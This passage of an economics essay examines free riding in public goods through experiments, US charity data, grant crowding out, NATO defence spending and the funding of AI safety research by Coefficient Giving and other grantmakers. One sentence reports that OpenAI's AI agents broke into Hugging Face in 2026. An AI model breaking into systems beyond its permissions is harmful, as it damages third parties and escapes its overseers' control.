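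Some of these small gifts may have been mistakes. A player who should give zero can err only by giving too much, so random errors would look like generosity. Someone who chose at random between 0 and 5 tokens would give 2.5 on average, about as much as the poor players in the groups that were always unequal.

The following table compares players at different distances from zero. It covers the Montpellier groups that went through a redistribution.

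| Player's tokens | Predicted gift | Average gift observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 4.6 to 6.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 8.1 to 10.1 |
| 25 | 12 | 11.2 to 13.7 |
| 35 | 22 | 22.5 to 22.9 |

Players exceeded their predicted gift by the largest share of their income when that prediction was zero or close to it. When the prediction was near the middle of the range they could give, their gifts came close to it on average. Andreoni's players who faced no compulsory contribution were predicted to give 3 of their 7 tokens and gave slightly less. Errors that pull gifts towards the middle of the range would explain much of this pattern.

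They do not explain all of it. In the groups that were unequal throughout, the rich players also gave more than predicted, although their predicted gift was already above the middle of their range. Players who had just become poor gave half as much as those who had been poor from the start, even though both faced the same payoffs. Rouaix and colleagues suggest that the newly poor may have been protesting their loss, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

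When the stakes are small, it is hard to tell whether players give because they misunderstand the game or because they want to help. A poor player in Montpellier who gave one token lost 17 points out of about 840, or 2 percent of their earnings for the round, and the other three players gained 45 points between them. People might behave differently if giving cost them a substantial part of their income.

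The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of large groups. Andreoni's theorem is about very large populations, but these experiments with curved payoffs used groups of three or four. Andreoni mentions an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams with groups of 100, compared with the usual 4 to 10. It used the standard design, in which the predicted gift is zero, so it could not show whether giving becomes limited to the richest as a group grows.

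A test of the theorem needs payoffs like those of Chan and colleagues, in which the threshold rises with the total, and groups large enough for players of middling wealth to stop giving. Enlarging the Montpellier groups would not be enough, because the threshold in that game would stay at 13 tokens however many people played, and everyone with more than that should still give.

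## What records of charity and alliances show

Over 85 percent of American households gave to charity in the two surveys that Andreoni used in 1988 as evidence against the basic model. Later surveys find lower rates, but the rates are still far higher than the basic model predicts. The records fit much better with the claim that a few people give most of the money.

### How many households give

The most detailed American figures come from a study that has followed more than 9,000 households since 2000. According to the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving Environment*, the share of households that gave to charity fell from 66.2 percent in 2000 to 49.6 percent in 2018. In a later analysis, which Indiana University Indianapolis announced in 2024, the share was 50.9 percent in 2018 and fell to 46.9 percent in 2020. Households that still gave donated an average of $3,116 in 2020,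 up from $2,792 in the years before the pandemic.

Another survey shows no such decline. *Charity*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the share of households giving $500 or more was about 47 percent in both 1991 and 2021. Small donors may have stopped giving while larger ones continued. But prices roughly doubled over that period, so if the $500 is not adjusted for inflation, the share giving the same real amount may have fallen.

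Even 46.9 percent is more than 300 times the share who give in the earlier example of a million people with evenly spread wealth. Andreoni's theorem also predicts that the average gift shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In a survey of research on charity, Andreoni and Abigail Payne report that Americans gave around 2 percent of their disposable income throughout the four decades to 2010, while the population grew by about half. *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026), from the charity monitor Give.org, puts the figure for 2025 at 1.7 percent, which is low by past standards but well above zero.

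The American population has grown too slowly for the theorem to explain the fall in participation since 2000. In the evenly spread example, the share who give is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. The population grew by about 18 percent between 2000 and 2020, which would reduce that share by about 8 percent, but the share of households giving fell by 29 percent.

People might instead stop giving because the rich now give so much. *Wise Giving Wednesday* reports a 2023 survey of people who had stopped giving. Among those with incomes above $70,000, 59 percent agreed that much richer people should give instead. That view is close to free riding, but agreeing with it does not establish why someone stopped.

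The share of affluent households that give to charity has also fallen, from 91 percent in 2015 to 81 percent in 2024, according to a Bank of America study cited in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fewer Rich Donors Gave Last Year, While Young Donors Gained Ground* (2025). Affluent households may be relying on billionaires to give, as poorer households may be relying on the affluent, or something else may be discouraging everyone.

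These surveys cover giving to any charity, but few people support any particular one. In 2023 the Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which collects records from fundraising software, covered 8,103 American organizations with 4.8 million donors, or about 600 donors each. Most people have never heard of a given charity and nobody has asked them to support it, so the fact that they don't give to it does not show that they are free riding. More than half of the donors gave $100 or less, whereas the model would lead us to expect mainly rich people making large gifts.

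### How much of the money comes from large donors

GivingTuesday's *Quarterly Fundraising Report* gives the project's results for the whole of 2023:

| Donor's gifts during the year | Share of donors | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or less | 53.5% | 1.9% |
| $101 to $500 | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| $501 to $5,000 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| Over $50,000 | 0.3% | 51.2% |

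Donors in the top row gave about $50 on average, and those in the bottom row about $230,000. If everyone who gave $500 or less had stopped, the charities would have lost 83 percent of their donors and 7 percent of their money.

The pattern has continued. NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base* reports that donations rose by 5 percent in 2025 while the number of donors fell by 3.6 percent, the fifth fall in a row. In the first quarter of 2026, donors who gave more than $50,000 were again 0.3 percent of all donors and gave 46.9 percent of the money, according to The NonProfit Times' *Fewer Donors, More Dollars, and Methodology Changes At FEP*. The 46.9 percent figure doesn't show that concentration has fallen since 2023, because the project has changed its methods and many people give at the end of the year.

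These records leave out some of the largest gifts. The 2023 figures exclude individual contributions above $10 million. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project also excludes organizations that raise more than $25 million a year, which removes about 90 percent of colleges and universities. Both exclusions make giving look less concentrated than it is. But the project weights its sample to resemble charities that file tax returns, and religious organizations don't have to file. Andreoni and Payne note that gifts to religion come largely from people with lower incomes, so including all religious gifts would make giving look less concentrated.

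National totals include these missing gifts but do not separate large donors from small ones. According to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), living individuals gave 64 percent of the total, foundations 19 percent, bequests 10 percent and corporations 7 percent. Much of the foundations' money came from rich donors, so the individuals' share leaves out part of what wealthy people provide.

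A single donor can noticeably change even these totals. Fortune (2026) reports that one estate left $3.1 billion to charity in 2025, which was about 5 percent of all American charitable bequests that year and equal to nearly a third of the increase since 2024.

Large donors also make a charity's income less steady. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Hidden Patterns Shaping American Philanthropy* (2024) describes an analysis of donations from 2015 to 2022 in which large donors tended to change their gifts with the economy and the stock market. Someone who gave $250 a year was likely to keep giving that amount whatever the economy did.

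### Other reasons why the rich give most of the money

The basic model predicts concentrated giving, but other theories do too. In the earlier warm-glow example with a Pareto distribution of wealth, the richest 0.3 percent would give about 14 percent of the money.

The project ranks donors by how much they gave, not by how much they own. In its records, the top 0.3 percent of donors gave 51 percent of the money, which seems to leave much for warm glow to explain. But some rich people give a lot and others give almost nothing, so ranking by gifts always puts more of the money at the top than ranking by wealth does. We therefore cannot tell from the records how much of the gap is due to the rich giving a larger fraction of their wealth.

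The records also don't measure how much each donor cares about a cause. A poor person who gives and a rich one who does not may have different tastes, as Fay and Hugo did in the earlier example. If tastes can differ without limit, the basic model can fit almost any list of donors.

It can do so only if donors have very strange tastes, though. Suppose one household has $60,000 left to live on after its gifts and another has $60 million, and both give to the same charity. In the basic model with logarithmic preferences, a contributor keeps (1 − a)G/a, where G is the total supply of the public good and a is the contributor's concern for it. The poorer household's ratio of a to 1 − a must therefore be a thousand times the richer one's. For the model to fit a charity with small donors at every level of income, concern would have to fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to wealth. More plausibly,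 small donors give for some reason other than to increase the total supply.

Some of them may give because they use what the gift pays for. Giving USA reports that religious organizations received $151.6 billion in 2025, about a quarter of all donations and more than any other kind of recipient. A congregation's building and clergy mainly serve its members, who may lose standing among people they know if they never contribute. Such gifts resemble membership fees, so they are poor evidence about contributions to a good that benefits everyone. But they explain only part of the mass giving, since the Lilly School found that 41.6 percent of households gave to secular causes in 2018 and 29 percent to religious ones.

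Rich donors choose different causes. Andreoni and Payne report that people who give more than $1 million mostly support education and health. Those gifts can also bring private returns, such as the donor's name on a hospital wing or influence over a university.

Some of the concentration of giving in these records comes from tax law, which makes giving cheaper for the rich. Under the American rules that took effect in 2026, a donor in the highest tax bracket who itemizes deductions can save up to 35 cents in federal income tax on each dollar given, so giving a dollar can cost as little as 65 cents. Most households do not itemize, so they pay the full dollar, less what they save through a small deduction that began the same year. In the basic model with logarithmic preferences, paying 65 cents per dollar raises a person's free-riding level as much as being 54 percent richer would.

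### Whether donors give less when others give more

Many motives could produce the same list of donors, so a better test of free riding is whether people give less to a charity when it receives money from elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns government grants. Early studies compared households' tax returns or survey answers with government spending in general, and could not match gifts to the public money that went to the same charities. Later studies examined each organization separately. According to Ribar and Wilhelm, most estimates of the fall in donations are between zero and 50 cents for each dollar of government support.

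Their own study covers 125 American relief and development organizations from 1986 to 1992. On average, each received about $13 million a year from private sources and nearly $10 million from governments. A respected charity may attract more of both kinds of funding, which would make comparisons between organizations misleading, so Ribar and Wilhelm compared each organization with itself over time. They also allowed for changes of leadership and for events in a given year that affected every organization working in the same region or on the same kind of problem.

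In the version of the analysis that found the most crowding out, an extra dollar of government money reduced private donations by 13 cents (at most 23, given the margin of error). An extra dollar spent by similar charities reduced donations by about 5 cents (at most 8). The effect of government money disappeared when Ribar and Wilhelm used the previous year's funding instead. If this holds for other causes, higher spending by similar charities is unlikely to be the main reason small donors are leaving.

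The estimates may still be too low. A famine can lead both governments and private donors to give more to the same charity, which would hide any tendency for government funding to displace donations. Ribar and Wilhelm controlled for many such events but acknowledged that they could not rule out the problem, because they found no outside influence that changed government funding without also affecting donors directly.

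Donors may also fail to cut their gifts because they do not know how much the government gives. Ribar and Wilhelm considered a purely altruistic donor who gives $1,000 to a charity that receives a $100 grant. Ignorance could hide full crowding out only if the donor were so unsure about the grant that they would pay up to $71 to learn its size. A charity will usually provide this information for free, so ignorance is probably not the main explanation.

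Donations can also fall because a charity with a new grant cuts back on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated the two effects using records from more than 8,000 American charities. To reduce bias from events such as famines, they used changes in grants caused by outside influences. They found that donations fell by about 75 percent of the grant, far more than in most earlier studies, and that almost all of this drop came from reduced fundraising.

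A grant of $10,000 led the average charity to cut its fundraising by $1,370, which reduced donations by $7,271. Including what it saved on fundraising, the charity was about $4,100 better off. Donors gave less mainly because the charity made less effort to reach them, not because they were reacting to the grant itself, so even a large fall in donations need not mean that donors are free riding.

This may help reconcile the two studies, since Ribar and Wilhelm's main estimates hold fundraising constant and so mostly measure donors' own response. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Ribar and Wilhelm report that leaving fundraising out of the analysis made little difference. The two studies also cover different kinds of charity and differ in how they account for events that affect both grants and gifts.

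British evidence suggests that grants do not always crowd out other income, even when charities can adjust their fundraising. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (2014), Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith compared charities that won national lottery grants with charities that applied and failed. Winning did not reduce charities' other income overall, and small charities benefited most. A small charity may use a grant to hire staff who raise more money, while a large one may already be raising as much as it needs.

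De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined many such estimates in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in data from outside the laboratory it was associated with an increase of 6 cents. The difference fits Ribar and Wilhelm's theory that crowding out can fade as the number of donors grows. It could also arise if some events attract both government support and donations, which would hide crowding out in the data from outside the laboratory.

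Very large increases in public spending may have a different effect. Ribar and Wilhelm cite Russell Roberts's work on the 1930s, when private poor relief in the United States declined as public relief expanded, and they warn against applying their own results to changes on that scale.

### Burden sharing in NATO

A military alliance fits the basic model better than a charity does. It has few members, their incomes differ enormously, and each can see roughly what the others spend. No tax deduction makes contributing cheaper for the richest member. If an alliance deters an attack on all its members, protecting one does not reduce the protection of another.

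Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the theory of public goods to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They argued that a large country gains more in total from deterrence than a small one and so buys more of it. The small country then already has most of the protection it wants, so it should spend less on defence, both in absolute terms and as a share of its income.

They tested this with data for 14 members in 1964, some of which appear here:

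| | National income (billions of dollars) | Share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569 | 9.0% |
| West Germany | 89 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 7.0% |
| France | 73 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 44 | 4.1% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the members by income and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This was statistically significant, but with so few countries, one exception could change it a lot. Portugal, near the bottom for income, ranked second for its share of spending because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73.

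The United States had 60 percent of the 14 members' combined income and paid 71 percent of their defence spending. If we treat each country as one person and give them all the same tastes, the basic model predicts a far more extreme division. The United States had about 518 billion dollars left after its defence spending, and in the model only countries with incomes above that amount would contribute. No other member had a fifth of that, so the model predicts that none of them would spend anything. Together they spent about 21 billion. As in the laboratory, the theory correctly predicted who would pay most but wrongly predicted that the others would pay nothing.

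The smaller allies had their own reasons to spend, since an army can put down a revolt or fight a neighbour as well as deter a common enemy. Cornes and Sandler's theory of joint products describes such private returns, and *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (Sandler and Forbes, 1980) applies it to NATO. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the alliance relied mainly on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could protect every member at once. From 1967 its strategy gave a larger role to conventional forces, which mostly protect the places where they are stationed. Members then had more reason to pay for their own conventional forces, and the link between a member's size and its burden weakened.

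Later tests have had mixed results. *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* (Sandler and Shimizu, 2014) found evidence that the link had returned by the end of that period. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) examined how each ally's spending responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. It concluded that most of the smaller allies did free ride but that, contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction, the smallest did not do so more than the others.

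In 2025 spending was still divided unequally, though less so than in 1964. NATO estimated in *Defence Expenditure of NATO Countries* (August 2025) that the United States had a little over half of the allies' combined national income and accounted for about 62 percent of their defence spending. Some of that money pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere, so the figure overstates the American contribution to NATO's common defence.

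Size no longer predicts which countries spend the largest share of their income on defence. The United States spent about 3.2 percent, less than Poland at 4.5 percent, Lithuania at 4.0, Latvia at 3.7 and Estonia at 3.4. The latter four border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad. They have far more to lose from an attack than a distant ally does, and they may doubt that others would come to their aid in time. In the model's terms, they care more about defence and get a larger private return from it, and these differences outweigh their smaller incomes.

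The allies also bargain over what each should pay, which the basic model does not allow. In June 2025 they agreed to aim to spend 3.5 percent of national income on core defence by 2035, up from the earlier target of 2 percent, although Spain said it could meet its obligations with less. A common percentage resembles Sugden's rule of reciprocity, with contributions measured as a share of income. No court can enforce the target, so a member that falls short mainly risks angering its allies and making them less willing to defend it.

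## Who pays for AI safety research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the nearest equivalent for AI safety research to NATO's published figures on each ally's defence spending. It estimates what 13 grantmakers gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund is one of the 13, since it runs a website through which donors fund safety projects. Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and expects to provide more than half in 2026.

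The table gives Manifund's figures in millions of dollars. Adding them up gives the totals and percentages.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
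| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

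Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, also supports global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 grants averaged about $390,000, and the 144 projects that received money through Manifund averaged about $41,000. Manifund estimates that Coefficient employs 75 of the roughly 140 people who work on AI safety at these organizations.

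### How reliable the figures are

Manifund added up the 2025 grants on the public lists of two Coefficient Giving funds. The AI fund's grants total $324.3 million. Grants from the fund for global catastrophic risks more generally total $85 million, some of which may have little to do with AI. The lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, more than the AI fund's list contains.

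Much of this money does not pay for research directly. Field-building, for example, includes training people who may later do research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants at $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024 but less than half of the $351 million.

The other 2025 figures are uncertain too. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, reports in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed over $50 million in 2025, some of it to reduce nuclear risks. A later job advertisement, which Manifund cites, lists over $75 million for all causes. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a charity that made $7.08 million in grants in 2025.

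These gaps do not change the finding that Coefficient provides most of the funding. Its share is about 61 percent even if we take the lowest figure for Coefficient and the highest for Longview, count all of Astralis's $30 million in 2025, and add the Future of Life Institute.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot, a training organization that also makes small grants, $25.6 million over three years, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Removing BlueDot and Manifund from the table would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point in either year.

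The 2026 figures are mostly plans. Coefficient reports that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone. It counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far, although Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

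The other grantmakers' plans are less certain. Longview has taken down the page that stated its aim of moving $200 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million, but that includes money for animal welfare. The table lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, while Trace, a database that Manifund also runs, lists $25 million. Manifund (2026) warns that Trace's totals are best guesses for funds that do not report their donations.

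Coefficient's share may fall less than the table shows. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, based partly on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million, Astralis stops at $60 million and Longview repeats the $75 million from its advertisement, Coefficient's share will be 64 percent rather than 54.

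### Whose money it is

The theory of voluntary giving concerns donors rather than the grantmakers who decide where the money goes. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

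Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If that $200 million all went to AI safety, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about $209 million, or 37 percent, of Manifund's total for that year. If none of it did, they supplied 72 percent. Even $209 million is more than the $157 million that all the other grantmakers gave together.

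In May 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker expected Good Ventures alone to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Moskovitz also gives through two other organizations in the table.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses invited evaluators to recommend grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the only funder. In the main round of 2026, Tallinn paid for $34.10 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz, Coefficient's largest donor, paid for $29.03 million. Nearly half of the fund's money for that round therefore came from Moskovitz, even though the fund looks like an alternative to Coefficient.

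The other is Lightcone Commons, a new organization with a similar process. When it launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders included Tallinn, with $10 million, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. It has since raised its estimate for the first round from $15–25 million to about $45 million, but its website no longer lists most funders' amounts.

The next table regroups the 2026 figures by funding source. It uses the amounts from Lightcone's launch and assumes that all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from Good Ventures.

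| Source of the money | Expected 2026 (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 1,034 | 56% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 13% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 44 | 2% |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 20 | 1% |
| Jan Beckers | 10 | 0.5% |
| All other donors | 494 | 27% |

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences. Beckers, a German technology investor, pays for the GTR fund. Most of the last row is money that Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis expect to give. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, and none dominates.

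Tallinn made his $10 million for Lightcone conditional on others giving another $10 million. He has also offered money for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's laboratories, including up to $5 million that depends on what other funders contribute. The basic model excludes conditional offers, but when there are only a few large funders, they can bargain with one another, as NATO's members do.

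### What AI companies pay for

Manifund's table covers grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing. It also leaves out the budgets of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European Union's AI Office. Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety is therefore lower than its share of the table. Adding about $150 million of this omitted spending for 2026 would bring its share below half, and adding $1.15 billion would bring it below a third.

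Even with full accounts from every company, it would be hard to decide how much of their safety spending to count as funding for a public good. An AI system that follows instructions, stays within its permissions and resists manipulation is easier to sell, so a company would pay for some safety research even if nobody else benefited. Such research is a joint product, with a private return as well as a public benefit.

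How much the public benefits also depends on whether the company shares its methods. A secret technique can still protect people whom the company's own systems might have harmed, but other developers cannot use it. The Foresight Institute, a charity that makes small grants for AI safety and other science, avoids this problem by requiring its grantees to release their work openly.

Companies have less reason to pay for independent scrutiny, and they can use what donors have already paid for. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main organizations to analyse the breach. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger, who heads Coefficient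 and so is hardly a neutral judge, told Smith that such work is a public good and that organizations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

Companies also hire people whose training donors paid for. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient has supported since 2019, reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient says these alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

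The companies in turn make safety research more expensive for everyone else. Berger notes that some people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. To compete, Coefficient encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries. If skilled researchers remain scarce, some of the increase in funding will buy higher pay instead of more research. The basic model leaves out this effect because it assumes that a unit of money always buys one unit of the public good.

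### What AI companies give to others

Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to trace, and several are small. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026. By comparison, Coefficient committed an average of over $11 million a day to its AI work in August 2026.

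Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contribute to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute. The fund does not publish how much each backer gave, so the companies' share is unknown. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and others in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems.

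Mercor, a company that supplies experts to help train AI systems, has committed $5 million to safety research. Its grants can include time from experts on its platform, and start-ups that sell AI training data cannot apply. The research may benefit everyone, but these terms promote Mercor's service and keep its money away from potential competitors.

The largest recent company gift is computing from the chipmaker Nvidia. In October 2026, it promised British researchers $50 million worth a year for five years, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports. That would make Nvidia the seventh-largest funder in the 2026 table. But the gift may cost Nvidia less than its stated value. If it costs half as much, Nvidia has the same free-riding level (the amount others must supply before a donor stops giving) as a company twice as rich that gives cash, in the basic model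 with logarithmic preferences.

Nvidia may also gain customers. It plans to provide the computing through its British cloud partners, and researchers who build their work on its chips may keep using them. Most of the computing is for Britain's wider safety and security research community, but some will go to laboratories that are also developing new AI models and robots, so it may not all be used for safety research.

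The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so what it can give depends on the company's value. It expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. AI resilience includes the safety of AI models, the effects of AI on young people, and defences against biological and cyber attacks. The foundation has also committed $25 billion over a longer period to AI resilience and curing diseases combined.

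The OpenAI Foundation's past giving was much smaller. OpenAI's nonprofit granted only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The foundation gave $40.5 million in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, but the money went to 208 American community organizations. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it had been finalizing in June, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply to it.

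In the basic model, neutrality depends on one donor's money being a perfect substitute for another's. For independent scrutiny, an AI company's money is not a perfect substitute for an unconnected donor's, because a laboratory that tests OpenAI's systems may seem less independent if OpenAI funds it. Astralis therefore refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

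Such ties may become harder to avoid. The Next Web points out that the next large source of philanthropic money is likely to be shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems many safety researchers examine.

### The part governments play

Governments contribute to some of the same programmes. The UK AI Security Institute hosts the Alignment Project and tests AI systems. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge with the government's AI standards centre. The programme funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

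Berger argues that philanthropy can help people build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire these people. He told Smith that the American and British institutes have had trouble keeping staff. On this view, governments, like companies, rely partly on private donors to help them prepare.

However, a government could easily match the private funding. The 13 grantmakers expect to give a total of about $5.40 per American in 2026. In the basic model with a very large population, a tiny amount of public spending per person can displace all private giving, because the donors are already paying for the entire supply. Whether AI safety donors would respond this way is uncertain, because some want research independent of governments, and public money may not pay for the projects they care about.

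### Whether the funders are the richest people or the most concerned

Moskovitz and Tuna are billionaires, but many people are richer. Like Hugo in the earlier example, they may give nothing because they care too little about the cause. Here a again measures how much a donor cares, as the share of their budget they would spend on the cause if nobody else supported it.

We can use the simple model's formula, w* = (1 − a)G/a, to estimate who would give. Here w* is the smallest total budget for the year at which a donor gives anything, and G is the total in Manifund's table. This is only an illustration, because G is an estimate and donors can spend more in one year and less in another.

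| Concern (a) | Budget needed to give in 2025 | Budget needed to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $56 billion | $183 billion |
| 0.1 | $5.1 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 0.5 | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| 0.9 | $63 million | $206 million |
| 0.99 | $5.7 million | $18.7 million |

The Gates Foundation does not appear in Manifund's bulletin. Berger estimates that Coefficient was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, which implies that Gates spent roughly $10 billion. In the model, a foundation with that budget would have given nothing to AI safety in 2025 if its a was below about 0.05. In 2026 that threshold rises to about 0.16, because other donors give more in total. So the absence of a much larger foundation does not contradict the theory. Unusual concern and enough money to act on it explain Coefficient's lead better than wealth alone does.

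Coefficient's budget provides another way to separate the two. In the model, a donor wants the total supply to equal *a* times the donor's full income, which is the donor's budget plus everyone else's gifts. In 2025, Coefficient's budget was about $1 billion and the other grantmakers gave $157 million. The total supply was $566 million, which implies an *a* of about 0.49.

Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026. If its a and other grantmakers' giving had stayed the same, doubling its budget would have raised its AI giving from $409 million to about $900 million. But the other grantmakers expect to give $852 million, which would have reduced Coefficient's giving to about $540 million at the same a. Coefficient expects to give $1 billion, which implies that its a has risen to about 0.65.

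That fits what Berger and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking have written. Both say AI has advanced faster than they expected, and both now take seriously the possibility of very powerful systems within a few years. The same advances may have led other donors to give more, so we can infer little about whether donors free ride on one another from the fact that most funders are growing at the same time.

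Staffing also limits how much Coefficient can give. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, each new grantmaker is likely to direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer, that money is usually granted a year later. Until Coefficient has enough staff to give as much as it would like, it may not respond to other people's gifts as the model predicts.

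A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that good opportunities were so hard to find, and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million well. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that some organizations deliberately seek other donors, for whom money is scarcer, and that some projects are worthwhile but less valuable than Coefficient's other options. An organization can therefore need more money even when the largest donor has more to spend.

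The model explains donors such as Tallinn less well. A pure altruist with an a of 0.9 would give in 2025 only after keeping $63 million for other purposes. Someone with an annual budget of $97 million would therefore give $34 million, about what Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If his budget were smaller, he would have to care even more about AI safety to give that much. The model explains Beckers even less well, since his commitment is €7 million to €17 million a year.

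These donors may instead be supporting somewhat different public goods. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Macroscopic focuses on misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of those systems. Astralis funds work in Europe and Asia, including China. If these donors care much more about their own priorities than about the rest of the field, they have little reason to stop giving because Coefficient gives, as in Chung's model of separate causes.

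But the causes overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main backers. Coefficient had also funded most of the five organizations that the commenter named. Separate interests therefore explain only some of the smaller funders' giving.

### How many small donors remain

Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. This was about 0.3 percent of the total in Manifund's table. Many others give directly to research organizations or through other funds, so 2,171 is a minimum for the number of small donors. Twenty times as many donors giving the same average amount would still provide only about 5 percent of the money.

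Pure altruism cannot explain their gifts, so most of these people must give for some other reason, such as warm glow or a sense of duty. Suppose one of these donors gives $690 and has $60,000 left, while all donors together give $566 million. In the logarithmic model, that gift is the best choice only for someone who would keep about $6 if nobody else gave. A donor who cares only about the $1.5 million in this fund would still keep only about $2,300.

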